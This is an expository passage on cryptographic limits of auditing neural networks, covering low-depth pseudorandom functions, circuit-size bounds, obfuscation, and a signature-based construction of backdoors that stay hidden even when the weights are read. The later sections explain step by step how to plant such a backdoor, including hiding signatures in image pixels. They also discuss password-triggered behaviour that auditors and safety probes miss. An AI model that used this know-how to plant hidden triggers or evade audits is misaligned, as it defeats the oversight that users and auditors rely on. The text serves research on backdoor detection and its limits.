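The i-th factor is aᵢ if xᵢ = 1 and 1 otherwise. Because the key is built into the circuit, each bit of this factor is 0, 1, xᵢ or NOT xᵢ. The circuit multiplies the factors and a₀ modulo Q to get an exponent y, then raises g to the power y.

Exponentiation normally takes a long sequence of squarings, but g is fixed, so the designer can precompute and store g, g², g⁴, g⁸ and so on. The circuit uses the bits of y to select stored powers, then multiplies them modulo P in a second product. In the toy example, the stored powers are 2, 4, 16 and 3. The input 101 gives y = 9 = 8 + 1, so the output is g⁸ × g = 3 × 2 = 6. The input 111 gives y = 1, which selects only the first power, so the output is 2.

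Kearns and Valiant had to include precomputed squares in the input. In this construction, the input affects only the exponent, so every n-bit string is a valid input, as the PRF game requires.

The remaining problem is multiplying a long list of numbers in constant depth. Beame, Cook and Hoover showed in 1986 how to use Chinese remaindering, which reconstructs a number from its remainders modulo several small primes. Their circuits used gates with two inputs and had depth proportional to log n. Reif and Tate later got the depth down to a constant with threshold gates. To multiply 3, 2, 1 and 7, for example:

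1. Take remainders modulo a small prime. Modulo 5, they are 3, 2, 1 and 2.
2. Look up each remainder as a power of a fixed number. Modulo 5, they are 2³, 2¹, 2⁰ and 2¹.
3. Add the exponents to get 5. Since 2⁴ = 1 modulo 5, this is the same as exponent 1, so the product's remainder is 2.
4. Do the same for other primes at the same time. Modulo 11 and 13, the remainders are 9 and 3.
5. Combine the remainders with constants computed in advance. The sum 2 × 286 + 9 × 650 + 3 × 495 is 7,907, and subtracting 11 × 715, where 715 = 5 × 11 × 13, leaves 42.

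If a factor is divisible by the small prime, the product's remainder is 0. Each small prime has only about log n bits, so the lookup tables have polynomial size. The other main operation is adding lists of numbers, which takes two layers of threshold gates.

These circuits can also be highly uniform. Division is in TC0 even under the strict uniformity condition that Chiang used for transformers. This is the main theorem of a 2002 paper by Hesse, Allender and Barrington. Their *Corrigendum to "Uniform constant-depth threshold circuits for division and iterated multiplication"* (2014) retracts part of a corollary but leaves the theorem in place.

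A standard method multiplies a list of numbers in four layers of threshold gates, so two products with their modular reductions would take more than eight. Naor and Reingold reduced the total to five. Their circuit uses the remainders of the first product without reconstructing the number. It also relies on further precomputation, which is possible because the possible factors in both products are known in advance. Krause and Lucks later reduced the depth to four.

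The low depth requires enormous circuits and heavy preprocessing, so these circuits are mainly a proof of feasibility, as Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen (2011) point out in *Pseudorandom Functions and Lattices*. The function itself is practical on an ordinary computer, where evaluating it takes about as much computation as two modular exponentiations. Michael Langberg implemented it in 1998. With no limit on depth, a PRF circuit can be as small as about 2n gates, according to *The Exact Complexity of Pseudorandom Functions*.

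### The version based on factoring

Naor and Reingold's second function is pseudorandom if Blum integers are hard to factor. The key contains two random numbers, aᵢ,₀ and aᵢ,₁, for each input position, and the bit xᵢ selects one of them. The function raises a random square g to the product of the selected numbers, modulo a Blum integer N. The output is the parity of the number of positions where both the result, written in binary, and a random string r from the key have a 1.

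For example, take N = 77 = 7 × 11, g = 4, the pairs (2, 3) and (4, 5), and r = 1000110. The input 10 selects 3 and 4, and 4¹² is 71 modulo 77, or 1000111 in binary. It shares three 1s with r, so the output is 1. The input 01 selects 2 and 5, and 4¹⁰ is 67, or 1000011. This shares two 1s with r, so the output is 0.

The security proof uses a generalised Diffie-Hellman assumption. Under this assumption, an attacker who can ask for g raised to the product of any selection of n secret numbers, except all n together, still can't compute g raised to the full product. Modulo a Blum integer N, anyone who could compute it could also factor N.

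This assumption makes the full value hard to compute, but not necessarily random-looking. The function therefore outputs the value's inner product mod 2 with a random string r, which does look random by a theorem of Goldreich and Levin. The proof replaces the answers with random bits one query at a time, so its security loss grows with the number of queries, whereas the DDH version loses only a factor of n.

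Evaluating the function again takes two products, and the same savings give circuits with five layers of majority gates. The function outputs only one bit at a time, but its security rests on the hardness of factoring, an older and better-studied assumption than DDH.

### Replacing noise with rounding

Quantum algorithms can factor integers and compute discrete logarithms in polynomial time, so they can break both Naor-Reingold functions. Banerjee and colleagues used LWE to build the first low-depth PRFs with no known efficient quantum attack. This was difficult because LWE is secure only if every answer contains a fresh random error, while a PRF must give the same answer whenever an observer repeats a query. The key can't store an error for each of the 2ⁿ inputs.

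They solved this by rounding the answers, which turns LWE into LWR. Rounding multiplies a number modulo q by p/q and takes the nearest whole number modulo p, where p is much smaller than q. With q = 32 and p = 4, every value from 20 to 27 becomes 3, so an observer who sees 3 learns that the exact value is in that range, but not which value it is.

To show that this is as hard as LWE, Banerjee and colleagues compare rounding an exact value with rounding a noisy one. If the exact value is 22 and the error is at most 2, the noisy value is between 20 and 24, so both values round to 3. The results can differ only when a value is near the edge of a rounding band. For this to be negligibly rare, the bands must be wider than the errors by more than any polynomial factor, so the proof needs a q that grows faster than any polynomial.

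Banerjee and colleagues' PRF has the same form as Naor and Reingold's. The key contains a random vector a and, for each of the k input bits, a matrix Sᵢ with small entries. The function multiplies a by the matrices whose input bits are 1 and rounds the result. Multiplying a long list of matrices doesn't appear to be possible in TC0, so they also give a version that uses polynomials. A Fourier transform turns multiplying polynomials into multiplying numbers coordinate by coordinate, so the function needs only Fourier transforms, iterated products of numbers and rounding, all of which are in TC0.

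The security proof uses a hypothetical computation that adds a small error after every multiplication. Later multiplications enlarge these errors, so the total error grows exponentially with k, and q must be larger still. For matrices of dimension 1,024 and typical error sizes, each factor can enlarge the error about 2,000 times. With 128-bit inputs, q would then need more than 1,400 bits. LWE at that dimension would be easy to break with such a large modulus, so the dimension would have to grow too.

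Banerjee and colleagues conjecture that much smaller moduli are safe. The errors in this PRF exist only in the proof, whereas in many lattice-based encryption schemes the attacker sees samples with tiny errors and can break the scheme by solving them. Their second construction rounds after each of log k stages of multiplication. It needs only a quasi-polynomial modulus, but the extra stages mean that its depth is no longer constant.

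### A weak PRF with a polynomial modulus

Qian's weak PRF, published in November 2026, is the function on which the hard-to-learn ReLU networks with two hidden layers are based. It uses one matrix-vector product modulo q, followed by rounding and a sum, and needs no long product.

In a toy example, q = 3, the key is s = (1, 2) and the input matrix M has rows (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 2). Modulo 3, the product Ms is (2, 1, 2). The fixed matrix sends (x₁, x₂, x₃) to (x₁ + x₃, −x₁ + x₂ + x₃, −x₂ + x₃), which here is (4, 1, 1). Dividing by 3 and rounding down gives (1, 0, 0), and the label is the sum of these entries modulo 3, which is 1. Without the rounding, the quotients would always add up to x₃, a linear function of the key, and Gaussian elimination would recover the key.

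All the numbers have logarithmically many bits because q is polynomial in the security parameter. A threshold circuit can compute the inner products, the rounding and the final sum in constant depth, without stored powers. The key can even be an ordinary input to the circuit.

The security proof starts from LWE samples (A, b), where b = As + e and e is a Gaussian error. It uses the set of vectors whose label is zero. Any vector is the sum of one from this set and a shift that sets the label. An error drawn uniformly from the set would therefore have no effect on the label, and the proof converts Gaussian errors into errors of this kind:

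1. Choose a random invertible matrix R and an offset β without looking at the samples, and replace each sample (A, b) with (RA, Rb + β). The new matrix is still uniformly random, and the new error is close to uniform on the zero-label set.
2. Pick a random label for each sample and use one random vector a₀, shared by all the samples, to build new input matrices. If a₀ · s = 1, these matrices have exactly the chosen labels under the key s.

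The condition in the second step holds with probability 1/q, so the proof loses a factor of about q in advantage, which is only polynomial. The first step is approximate, but the proof can make it more accurate without changing the PRF. Qian can therefore fix q first and then choose the accuracy based on how many samples the observer uses, so the proof doesn't need to limit the number of samples in advance.

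Anyone who can break the function can solve LWE. A quantum algorithm can then use the method for solving LWE to solve worst-case lattice problems, such as estimating the length of the shortest vector in any given lattice to within a factor of roughly q. The Lean verification covers four theorems, nine lemmas and three corollaries, including the conversion of the errors.

The function is only a weak PRF, and an observer that chooses its inputs can break it easily. If every row of M except the first is zero, the label is 0 when the first row times s is 0 modulo q, and q − 1 otherwise. A random function would produce all q labels on such inputs. The observer can also recover the ratio of any two key entries by trying all q values, which takes polynomial time because q is polynomial. Ding, Jain and Komargodski's general method for turning weak PRFs into strong ones gives strong PRFs from LWE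 in NC1, a class that contains TC0 and allows logarithmic depth, but Qian claims only weak security for the function in TC0.

| Function | Assumption | Efficient quantum attack | Inputs | Modulus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naor and Reingold, first version | DDH | Yes | Chosen by the observer | A prime large enough for DDH to be hard |
| Naor and Reingold, second version | Factoring Blum integers | Yes | Chosen by the observer | A number too large to factor |
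| Banerjee and colleagues, polynomial version | LWE over polynomials | None known | Chosen by the observer | Exponential in the input length, for the proof |
| Qian | Worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers | None known | Random | Polynomial, but with a very high exponent |

No function in the table has a quantum-resistant proof, security against chosen inputs and a polynomial modulus all at once.

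### Circuits too weak for a PRF

An observer can break any supposed PRF in AC0 with two queries. It queries the function at a random input, then at the same input with one randomly chosen bit flipped. An AC0 circuit almost always gives the same output both times, because almost all of its Fourier weight is on small subsets of the input bits. A random function does so only half the time, so the observer's advantage is close to 1/2.

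This attack needs chosen inputs, so AC0 may still contain weak PRFs. *Fast Pseudorandom Functions Based on Expander Graphs* (Applebaum and Raykov, 2016) builds one from AC0 circuits of depth 3. The input lists positions in the key, and the function reads the key bits at those positions and combines small groups of them with a fixed rule. Its security is based on a version of Goldreich's one-way function, which applies a simple rule to many small groups of input bits that barely overlap. Random inputs rarely select groups that overlap much, but an observer that chooses its inputs can select the same group twice and see the same output bit both times. Like anything in AC0, the function has at most quasi-polynomial security even with random inputs.

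To defend against chosen inputs, Applebaum and Raykov first scramble the input with a secret inversion and multiplication in a finite field. This step requires majority gates, so the resulting strong PRF is in TC0, which they consider essentially the lowest possible class.

Adding parity gates to AC0, or gates that test whether the number of 1s is divisible by some other prime, makes the attacks harder. Razborov and Smolensky showed in the 1980s that low-degree polynomials approximate all such circuits. An observer can test for this property, but the known tests need a quasi-polynomial number of chosen queries. Ball, Ducros and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Pseudorandom Functions in AC0[2] in the Bounded-Query Setting*, note that any test for low-degree polynomials needs about this many, and that nobody has found a fundamentally different attack in more than thirty years.

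The attack rules out PRFs with subexponential security in these classes, but not PRFs secure against every polynomial-time observer. If the TC0 constructions are subexponentially secure, Viola's method produces PRFs with quasi-polynomial security from AC0 circuits with parity gates. It hashes the input down to a few bits and applies a TC0 function to the result. Ball and colleagues also propose a depth-3 candidate that may resist even subexponential-time observers that make at most a fixed quasi-polynomial number of queries. Their evidence is that the candidate resists several known types of attack; they do not reduce its security to an established problem.

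Two layers of unweighted threshold gates are also too weak. Here "unweighted" means that the weights are whole numbers of at most polynomial size. An observer can break any such circuit as follows:

1. Choose two random left halves of an input, u and u′, and two random right halves, v and v′.
2. Query the four inputs uv, uv′, u′v and u′v′, and record whether the number of 1s among the answers is even.
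3. Repeat this polynomially many times.

The count is even half the time for a random function, but noticeably more often for a depth-2 circuit. At least one gate in the circuit's first layer (or a constant) must agree or disagree with the output slightly more often than chance. The weighted sum at such a gate adds a contribution from the left half of the input to one from the right half, and each contribution takes only polynomially many values. The output is therefore correlated with a condition of the form "the left half is in set A and the right half is in set B", and this correlation makes even counts more frequent.

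Strong PRFs with unweighted gates therefore need at least three layers, and Krause and Lucks's version of the Naor-Reingold function uses four. In 2004, Naor and Reingold listed as an open question whether three layers are enough.

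## Predicting a network whose weights are known

A PRF makes a network's outputs hard to predict only for people who lack the key. Someone who has the weights can predict every output by running the network. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues make this point about programs in general in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2012).

For someone who has the weights, the claim about predictors must therefore be about how much computation prediction takes. Suppose a network has s gates, and a tenfold reduction in computation counts as significant.

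- An exact cheaper predictor is a circuit with at most s/10 gates that gives the network's answer on every input.
- An approximate cheaper predictor also has at most s/10 gates, but only has to be right on some stated share of inputs, such as 75% or 99%.

A cheaper circuit may exist even if nobody can find it efficiently by studying the weights.

### Levin's trick

*The Exact Complexity of Pseudorandom Functions*, by Fan, Li and Yang, shows almost exactly how small a PRF's circuits can be when each gate can compute any function of two bits, such as AND or XOR. If PRFs exist, some PRF on n-bit inputs has circuits with 2n + o(n) gates, where o(n) is a term that becomes negligible compared with n. No PRF has circuits with fewer than 2n − 2 gates.

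The small PRF comes from a method that Leonid Levin introduced in the 1980s. The method compresses the input to a short hash, using a secret, randomly chosen hash function, and then applies a PRF to the hash. Suppose a PRF takes m³ gates on m-bit inputs. It would take 10²⁷ gates on a billion-bit input, but only about 17 million on a 256-bit hash. If the hash function takes two gates per input bit, or two billion in total, the PRF accounts for less than 1% of the circuit.

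The result is still a PRF. If a truly random function replaced the inner PRF, no efficient observer could tell the difference, and every answer would be an independent random bit unless two different queries had the same hash. With an ideal 256-bit hash, the probability of such a collision among a billion queries is below 10⁻⁵⁹. Choosing the queries cleverly doesn't help, because the answers contain no information about the hash function until a collision happens.

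The inner function must be a strong PRF. The argument fails for a weak PRF such as Qian's, because hashes of chosen inputs are not uniformly random. Ding, Jain and Komargodski (2026), in *Pseudorandom Functions in NC1 from LWE/LPN/CDH*, note that hashing before a weak PRF either needs extra assumptions or is heuristic.

Fan, Li and Yang hash with only two gates per input bit by using a graph with one edge for each bit. Each vertex outputs the parity of the bits on its edges. For example, four vertices all joined to each other have six edges, so six input bits give four parities. Each parity covers three bits and takes two XOR gates, so the example uses eight gates in total. Two different inputs have the same parities only if the edges where they differ form closed loops, which takes at least three differences in this graph. Larger graphs without short loops, combined with a random shuffle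 of the input bits, rarely fail to distinguish two inputs. The hash also includes a random sample of the input bits to distinguish inputs that differ in more than half their positions. Repeating the compression on the shorter output adds only o(n) gates.

### Why smaller circuits are not pseudorandom

The lower bound needs no assumption. An observer can recognise any circuit with fewer than 2n − 2 gates by running the following test on every pair of input positions:

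1. Set the other n − 2 bits at random.
2. Query all four settings of the pair, and note which function of two bits the answers form.
3. Repeat n times.

Of the 16 functions of two bits, two are XOR-like (XOR and its negation) and eight are AND-like, meaning that an odd number of their four outputs are 1. A random function produces an XOR-like result in one repetition out of eight and an AND-like result in one out of two, so both kinds almost certainly appear for every pair. Every circuit with fewer than 2n − 2 gates has some pair for which at least one kind never appears.

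One can find that pair by following each input bit through the circuit until its path branches or reaches the output. If the paths of two bits meet, the output depends on those two bits only through the gate where they meet. No setting of the other bits can then produce an XOR-like result if that gate is AND-like, or an AND-like result if it is XOR-like. If an input bit is not connected to anything, no pair containing it can produce either kind of result.

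If no two paths meet, the circuit must have at least 2n − 2 gates. Suppose it has s gates, which have 2s incoming wires in total. Of the n + s inputs and gates, the n where the paths end have at least two outgoing wires each, and the other s have at least one each. The output may have none, which lowers the total by at most 2. So 2s ≥ 2n + s − 2, which gives s ≥ 2n − 2.

For n = 128, the test takes about 4.2 million queries and misclassifies a random function as a small circuit about three times in 10,000.

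### Wires in threshold circuits

Fan, Li and Yang prove similar bounds on the number of wires in threshold circuits. If TC0 contains a PRF, then for every large enough depth d some PRF has depth-d circuits with n^(1+O(1.61^−d)) wires. Every PRF needs at least n^(1+Ω(c^−d)) wires at depth d, for some constant c > 1.61. If we ignore the constant factor hidden by the O, the extra exponent in the upper bound is about 0.008 at depth 10, so a PRF with a million input bits would take about 1.12 million wires.

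The construction again uses Levin's trick, with a hash that encodes the input with an error-correcting code and samples random positions of the encoded input. The code ensures that any two different inputs have encodings that differ in a constant fraction of positions. The construction adds at least four layers to the inner PRF, so with Krause and Lucks's four-layer PRF it has at least eight. Since these circuits compute PRFs, even threshold circuits with barely more than n wires can be impossible for an outsider to learn.

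For the lower bound, the observer flips one random bit of a random input, as in the attack on AC0. The output of a sparse threshold circuit also stays the same more often than a random function's would. If we fix most of the input bits at random, gates with many inputs usually become almost constant, because the fixed part of the weighted sum outweighs the rest. We can choose the remaining free bits so that each gate with few inputs depends on at most one of them. This removes a layer and leaves at least n^0.99 free bits, so we can repeat it for every layer.

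A random function also gives the same answer half the time, so the observer has to compare many answers. It tries every setting of about 2 log log n other input bits and accepts only if the flip never changes the answer. For n = 1,024 this means 256 comparisons, and a random function passes them all with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. For a sparse circuit of depth 4, the proof's lower bound on this probability is about one in a billion. This bound is only polynomially small in n, so repeating the test distinguishes the circuit from a random function. The proof requires n to be sufficiently large, so these figures only illustrate the size of the gap.

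### Most keys, and approximate predictors

Fan, Li and Yang define the size of a PRF as the size of its largest member, so their theorem establishes only that some key gives a function needing 2n − 2 gates. But the test in their proof recognises every function with a smaller circuit, so an observer could break the PRF if more than a negligible fraction of keys gave such functions. All but a negligible fraction of keys therefore give functions that need 2n − 2 gates, even when the key is known.

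We can also extend the argument to circuits that are right on 99% of inputs by counting how often each kind of function appears. Each repetition makes four queries, so the errors affect at most 4% of repetitions. Therefore, for some pair, either the XOR-like or the AND-like results appear at most 4% of the time, while a random function produces each kind at least 12.5% of the time.

The proof for threshold circuits allows fewer errors. Its main lemma covers circuits that are wrong on at most one input in 8^(d+1), which is one in 32,768 at depth 4. The lemma counts an error if any of the compared answers is wrong, so the limit for a single output bit is even stricter.

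At lower accuracies, predicting a PRF can take far fewer gates than computing it. Take three PRFs A, B and C with independent keys, where A and B have about 2n gates each and C has n³. The network outputs B(x) if A(x) = 1, and C(x) otherwise. This is also a PRF, because replacing all three with random functions gives a random function. But B alone agrees with the network on about 75% of inputs (those where A(x) = 1 and half of the others) and uses roughly n²/2 times fewer gates. Someone who can read the keys from the weights can therefore approximate the network with little computation, while an outsider can't predict it at all.

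### How much the size bounds settle

Every function has a smallest circuit, so some networks have no smaller exact equivalent. Fan, Li and Yang show that, if PRFs exist, some networks with 2n + o(n) gates are also unpredictable to any efficient observer who sees only their inputs and outputs. Once n is large, even unlimited study of the weights cannot yield an exact equivalent 1% smaller, because none exists.

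Nearly all the gates are there to read and hash the input, so the reason has little to do with cryptography. Any function that depends on all n bits needs at least n − 1 two-input gates, and pseudorandomness only doubles that minimum. Parity, which takes exactly n − 1 XOR gates, also has no smaller equivalent, yet it is easy to learn.

Real models use far more computation per input bit. A language model with seven billion weights performs about 14 billion arithmetic operations per token, and a token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries 17 bits. A lower bound of 2n gates would rule out only predictors with fewer than about 34 gates per token. Much larger bounds are difficult to prove. In 2021, the best known lower bound for any explicit function was about 3.1n.

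Counting arguments give much larger lower bounds, but not for an explicit function. A network might store a random table of 2²⁰ bits and look up its 20-bit input. Small circuits are so few that nearly every such table needs more than 25,000 two-input gates, and more than 6,000 even for 75% accuracy. The network is still easy to learn, because an outsider can copy the table with about a million queries. An ordinary computer that stores the table can answer with a single memory access, so the gate count is a poor guide to its running time.

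### Cheaper equivalents that nobody can find

Some networks are larger than they need to be. For example, a network that computes a PRF with n³ gates has a much smaller exact equivalent if the same PRF has circuits with 2n + o(n) gates. Levin's trick doesn't give this equivalent, because it produces a new PRF instead of a smaller circuit for the old one.

*On the Complexity of Computing Two Nonlinearity Measures* (2014) recounts Kabanets and Cai's proof that, if subexponentially strong PRFs exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the size of a function's smallest circuit from its truth table. Such an algorithm could distinguish PRFs from random functions, which almost always need huge circuits.

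The difficulty remains even when the weights are known. Suppose a network contains a fixed string y, twice as long as its input, and outputs 1 exactly when a pseudorandom generator maps the input to y. If the designer picked y by running the generator, at least one input produces a 1, but if the designer picked y at random, the network almost certainly outputs 0 on every input. No efficient analyst can tell these cases apart from the weights, because doing so would break the generator. An analyst who predicts 0 for every input will be right on nearly all of them in both cases, but cannot confirm that the network never outputs 1.

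### Short explanations and fast predictions

"This network is the Naor-Reingold function with key k" is a complete explanation and hardly longer than the key. It doesn't save any computation, because predicting an output still requires evaluating the function. A table of all the outputs is much longer but makes each prediction a simple lookup. For a PRF with 20-bit inputs and one-bit outputs, the table takes up 128 kilobytes and gives each answer in one memory access, while a 16-byte key requires a full evaluation each time.

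*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) derives limits on explanations from their length alone, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. It proves that a perfect explanation of a model can't be shorter than the shortest program for the model. This is almost true by definition, since any program that agrees with the model everywhere is a program for the model.

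An explanation shorter than that must be wrong on some input, but perhaps on only one. For example, a network might refuse every request except one that contains a secret 128-bit password. "It always refuses" is shorter than any description that includes the password, and it is almost perfectly accurate. It is good enough for predicting typical behaviour, but it leaves out the backdoor that an auditor would be looking for.

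Rao treats Kolmogorov complexity as the minimal mental effort needed to understand a function. PRFs are a counterexample, because reading their short programs doesn't help a person predict the outputs.

Rao also shows that for smooth functions of d variables, an explanation with error δ needs at most about (L/δ)^d log(L/δ) bits, where L limits how quickly the output can change. Rao concludes that models with many inputs are particularly hard to explain, but the formula is an upper bound, and many functions need far fewer bits. A constant function has a one-line explanation however many inputs it has, and no network needs an explanation much longer than its list of weights.

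### Why query hardness does not extend to the weights

The proof that a predictor breaks a PRF relies on the observer passing the predictor's queries to the sealed box. If the predictor also needs the weights, the observer can't supply them, so the proof doesn't show that such a predictor breaks the PRF. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues from PRF security that efficient probes of a network's activations can't predict certain hidden triggers. However, its proof treats the network as an oracle, and its appendix only conjectures that the result extends to weight access, which would require indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).

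In a straightforward implementation, some neuron holds the PRF's output, and anyone who can see that neuron can read it. To prevent this, a designer has to obfuscate the network, that is, rewrite it so that it computes the same function but is unintelligible.

The strongest form of obfuscation would make the weights useless except for running the network. Barak and colleagues call this a virtual black box, meaning that anything someone can efficiently compute from the obfuscated program, they could also efficiently compute with query access alone. They published a proof in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program, even if it only has to hide a single bit.

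In outline, the proof uses two programs and two random secret strings, α and β. Program P outputs β on input α and zeros on every other input. Program T takes another program as its input and outputs 1 if that program turns α into β. With query access, P looks like a program that always outputs zeros, because nobody can guess α. Anyone with the code, however scrambled, can run T on P and get 1, whereas T would output 0 if P always output zeros. This reveals one bit that query access hides, and it doesn't require knowing α or β.

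Combining these into a single circuit is harder, because a circuit has a fixed input length and can't take its own full description as input. Barak and colleagues' circuit therefore supplies an encrypted copy of α and can apply one logic gate at a time to encrypted bits. Someone who has the circuit's description, which an outsider lacks, can use these operations to run the circuit on the encrypted α gate by gate. The circuit reveals its secret when the result decrypts to β.

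The result is a family of programs whose original source code anyone can recover from any equivalent program, in time roughly quadratic in that program's running time. No efficient algorithm can recover the source code from queries alone. The construction needs only one-way functions, and it works even against obfuscators with unlimited computing time. Barak and colleagues use the Naor-Reingold PRFs to construct such programs in TC0, assuming, for example, that factoring is hard. They also construct PRFs whose key anyone can extract from any program that evaluates them. Some constant-depth threshold circuits therefore reveal more to someone who has the weights than to someone who can only query the circuit, however the weights are rewritten. These examples are contrived, however, and the theorem leaves open whether a designer can hide a particular secret in a particular network.

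iO provides a weaker guarantee. If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient observer can tell their obfuscated versions apart. For example, "a AND (b OR c)" and "(a AND b) OR (a AND c)" are equivalent, so after padding them to the same size, their obfuscations would look alike. The definition doesn't promise to hide any particular secret. If every equivalent circuit reveals the key, as with Barak and colleagues' special PRFs, then the obfuscated circuit reveals it too.

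However, if some equivalent circuit of the same size hides a secret, the obfuscation hides it too. Anyone holding that circuit could obfuscate it, and the result would look the same as an obfuscation of the original. Some backdoor results in later sections rely on this property.

The property also applies to the search for predictors that need less computation. Suppose a designer pads a small network with useless gates and obfuscates it. The result has a much smaller equivalent, the original network. But an efficient method for recovering a small and almost always correct version from the obfuscation would also work on every other equivalent circuit of the padded size, since one could obfuscate that circuit first. If there is even one such circuit on which no efficient method works, then none works on the obfuscated network.

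With unlimited computing time, iO is easy to achieve by replacing each circuit with the alphabetically first of its smallest equivalents, which makes equivalent circuits identical. An efficient algorithm that finds the smallest exact predictor of any network, breaking ties alphabetically, would therefore be an efficient iO.

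## A planted backdoor built from a signature check

Anyone who has the weights of a PRF network also has its key. With a digital signature, however, anyone can check it using a public key, but making one requires a secret key. Goldwasser and colleagues used this property to add a backdoor to any classifier. The network contains only the public key, so reading the weights doesn't reveal how to trigger the backdoor.

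### Backdoor and Activate

The definition measures a malicious training procedure against an honest one. The honest procedure, Train, takes labelled data and returns a classifier h that outputs 1 or −1. The malicious side consists of two efficient algorithms:

- Backdoor takes data of the same kind and returns a classifier h̃ and a backdoor key.
- Activate takes an input x and the backdoor key, and returns an altered input x′ within a fixed distance γ of x, such that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

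In the bank example, the outside company runs Backdoor, delivers h̃ to the bank, and later runs Activate for applicants who pay. A second version of the definition covers models whose output can be any number from −1 to 1. In this version, Activate also takes a target of 1 or −1 and must bring the output close to it.

The backdoor is undetectable under query access if no efficient observer who can only submit inputs and see outputs can tell whether a classifier came from Backdoor or Train, whatever the data. Since an observer can measure accuracy, h̃ must be about as accurate as h, and ordinary data must almost never contain a trigger. The next section covers the stronger form of undetectability, in which the observer also sees the weights.

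A backdoor that opens with a secret password is enough to meet the query-access definition. Goldwasser and colleagues start with an example that splits the input's coordinates into n groups and draws a secret bit for each group. The backdoor opens when the parity of the number of non-negative coordinates in every group matches that group's secret bit. Someone who knows the bits can open it by flipping the sign of at most one coordinate per group. With 128 groups, an observer who makes a billion queries opens the backdoor with probability below 10⁻²⁹, and this bound needs no hardness assumption.

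However, the secret bits are in the weights, where anyone can read them. Someone who collects enough altered inputs can also work out the secret bits and then alter inputs without paying the company. The signature construction fixes both problems.

### Non-replicability and adversarial examples

A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing altered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The definition compares two attackers, neither of which has the backdoor key. Both receive h̃, but only one can ask for Activate's output on polynomially many inputs of its choice. Each tries to produce two inputs within distance γ of each other that h̃ classifies differently, without reusing an altered input from Activate. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker with access to Activate, some efficient attacker without it succeeds almost as often.

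The definition has to be comparative because many honest classifiers already have adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that they misclassify. An attacker may be able to find these without Activate, so such classifiers could not satisfy a definition that forbade finding them.

A backdoor differs from ordinary adversarial examples because only the key holder can use it. It can also exist where honest training guarantees no adversarial examples. If Train has this guarantee and Backdoor adds a non-replicable backdoor, every input to h̃ has a misclassified neighbour that no efficient algorithm can find without the key. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this hinders certifying robustness. An efficient test that correctly certified classifiers as free of adversarial examples would have to pass h and fail h̃, so it would also detect the backdoor. If the backdoor is undetectable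 under query access, no such test can rely on queries alone.

Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors can also work with a smaller change to the input. In d dimensions, random inputs are usually within a distance of about √d of any non-trivial classifier's decision boundary, but these backdoors need a change of only about d^ε, for a small ε.

### Digital signatures

A signature scheme consists of three efficient algorithms. Gen produces a secret signing key and a public verification key. Sign uses the signing key to compute a signature σ for a message m. Verify uses the verification key to accept or reject the pair (m, σ).

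Leslie Lamport's scheme from the 1970s builds signatures from a one-way function f. Before signing a single bit, the signer picks two random strings s₀ and s₁ and publishes f(s₀) and f(s₁). The signature of 0 is s₀ and the signature of 1 is s₁, and anyone can check either by applying f. Someone who has seen only s₀ would have to invert f to sign a 1. A message of k bits requires k such pairs.

Each of Lamport's keys can safely sign only one message. A signer who signs both 00 and 11 reveals all four strings, and anyone can then combine them to sign 01. Later schemes can sign any number of messages with one key, and Rompel proved in 1990 that one-way functions are necessary and sufficient for such schemes.

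The backdoor needs a strongly unforgeable signature scheme. A forger receives the public key and can request signatures on polynomially many messages of its choice. It wins if it produces any valid pair (m, σ) that it did not receive, even a second signature on a message already signed. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient forger has only a negligible chance of winning.

### The backdoored classifier

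Suppose signatures are n bits long and the classifier's input has more than n + 1 bits. Backdoor trains an honest classifier h, runs Gen, and treats each input as three parts: n bits σ, one bit y, and the rest, w. The new classifier is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The backdoor key is the signing key. Activate sets y to 0 to force an output of 1, or to 1 to force an output of −1. It then signs (w, y) and replaces σ with the signature, changing at most n + 1 bits in total.

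In an image, these can be the lowest bits of some of the colour values, where a change is invisible. A 32 × 32 pixel image has 3,072 colour values, so a 512-bit signature and the target bit fit into the lowest bits of about a sixth of them. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built a version of this attack for image classifiers. A decoder extracts the hidden message and signature from fixed pixel positions. If the signature is valid, a switch replaces the classifier's prediction.

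The two classifiers can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Suppose an efficient searcher could find an input where they differ, given the full description of both. Then a forger could use the searcher as follows:

1. Take the public key that it is trying to attack.
2. Train an honest classifier h, and add a check for this public key to get h̃.
3. Give the searcher both networks, with all their weights.
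4. Split the input that the searcher returns into w, y and σ, and output (w, y) with the signature σ.

The forger succeeds whenever the searcher does, so the searcher's chance of success must be negligible. The proof works even against a searcher who has the weights, because h̃ depends on the signing key only through the public key, which the forger already has.

The same idea shows that the backdoor is undetectable under query access. The forger runs an observer, answers its queries with h̃, and checks each query for a valid signature, which it can output as a forgery. If no query contains one, h and h̃ give identical answers. The observer's advantage is therefore at most the probability that the forger finds a valid signature.

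To prove non-replicability, Goldwasser and colleagues show how an attacker without access to Activate can imitate one that has it. The first attacker generates its own pair of keys, puts the public key into h̃, and runs the second attacker on this modified network. The first attacker has the matching signing key, so it can answer every request for an altered input. If the second attacker then finds a new altered input, that input almost certainly doesn't contain a valid signature, since that would be a forgery. It must be an ordinary adversarial example, which also works on the original h̃.

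The construction works for every training procedure and needs only one-way functions, which Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) call the minimal cryptographic assumption in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They also note that Goldwasser and colleagues do not analyse whether someone without the key could find adversarial examples as strong as the backdoor's. If h is already easy to fool, the signing key gives an attacker little extra power.

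### Verification in constant depth

Verifying a signature usually takes many sequential steps, but the signer can run the verification circuit in advance and include every gate's value in the signature. The network then checks in parallel that each value follows from that gate's inputs, and a single AND gate combines the results. This turns any signature scheme into one that a constant-depth network can verify.

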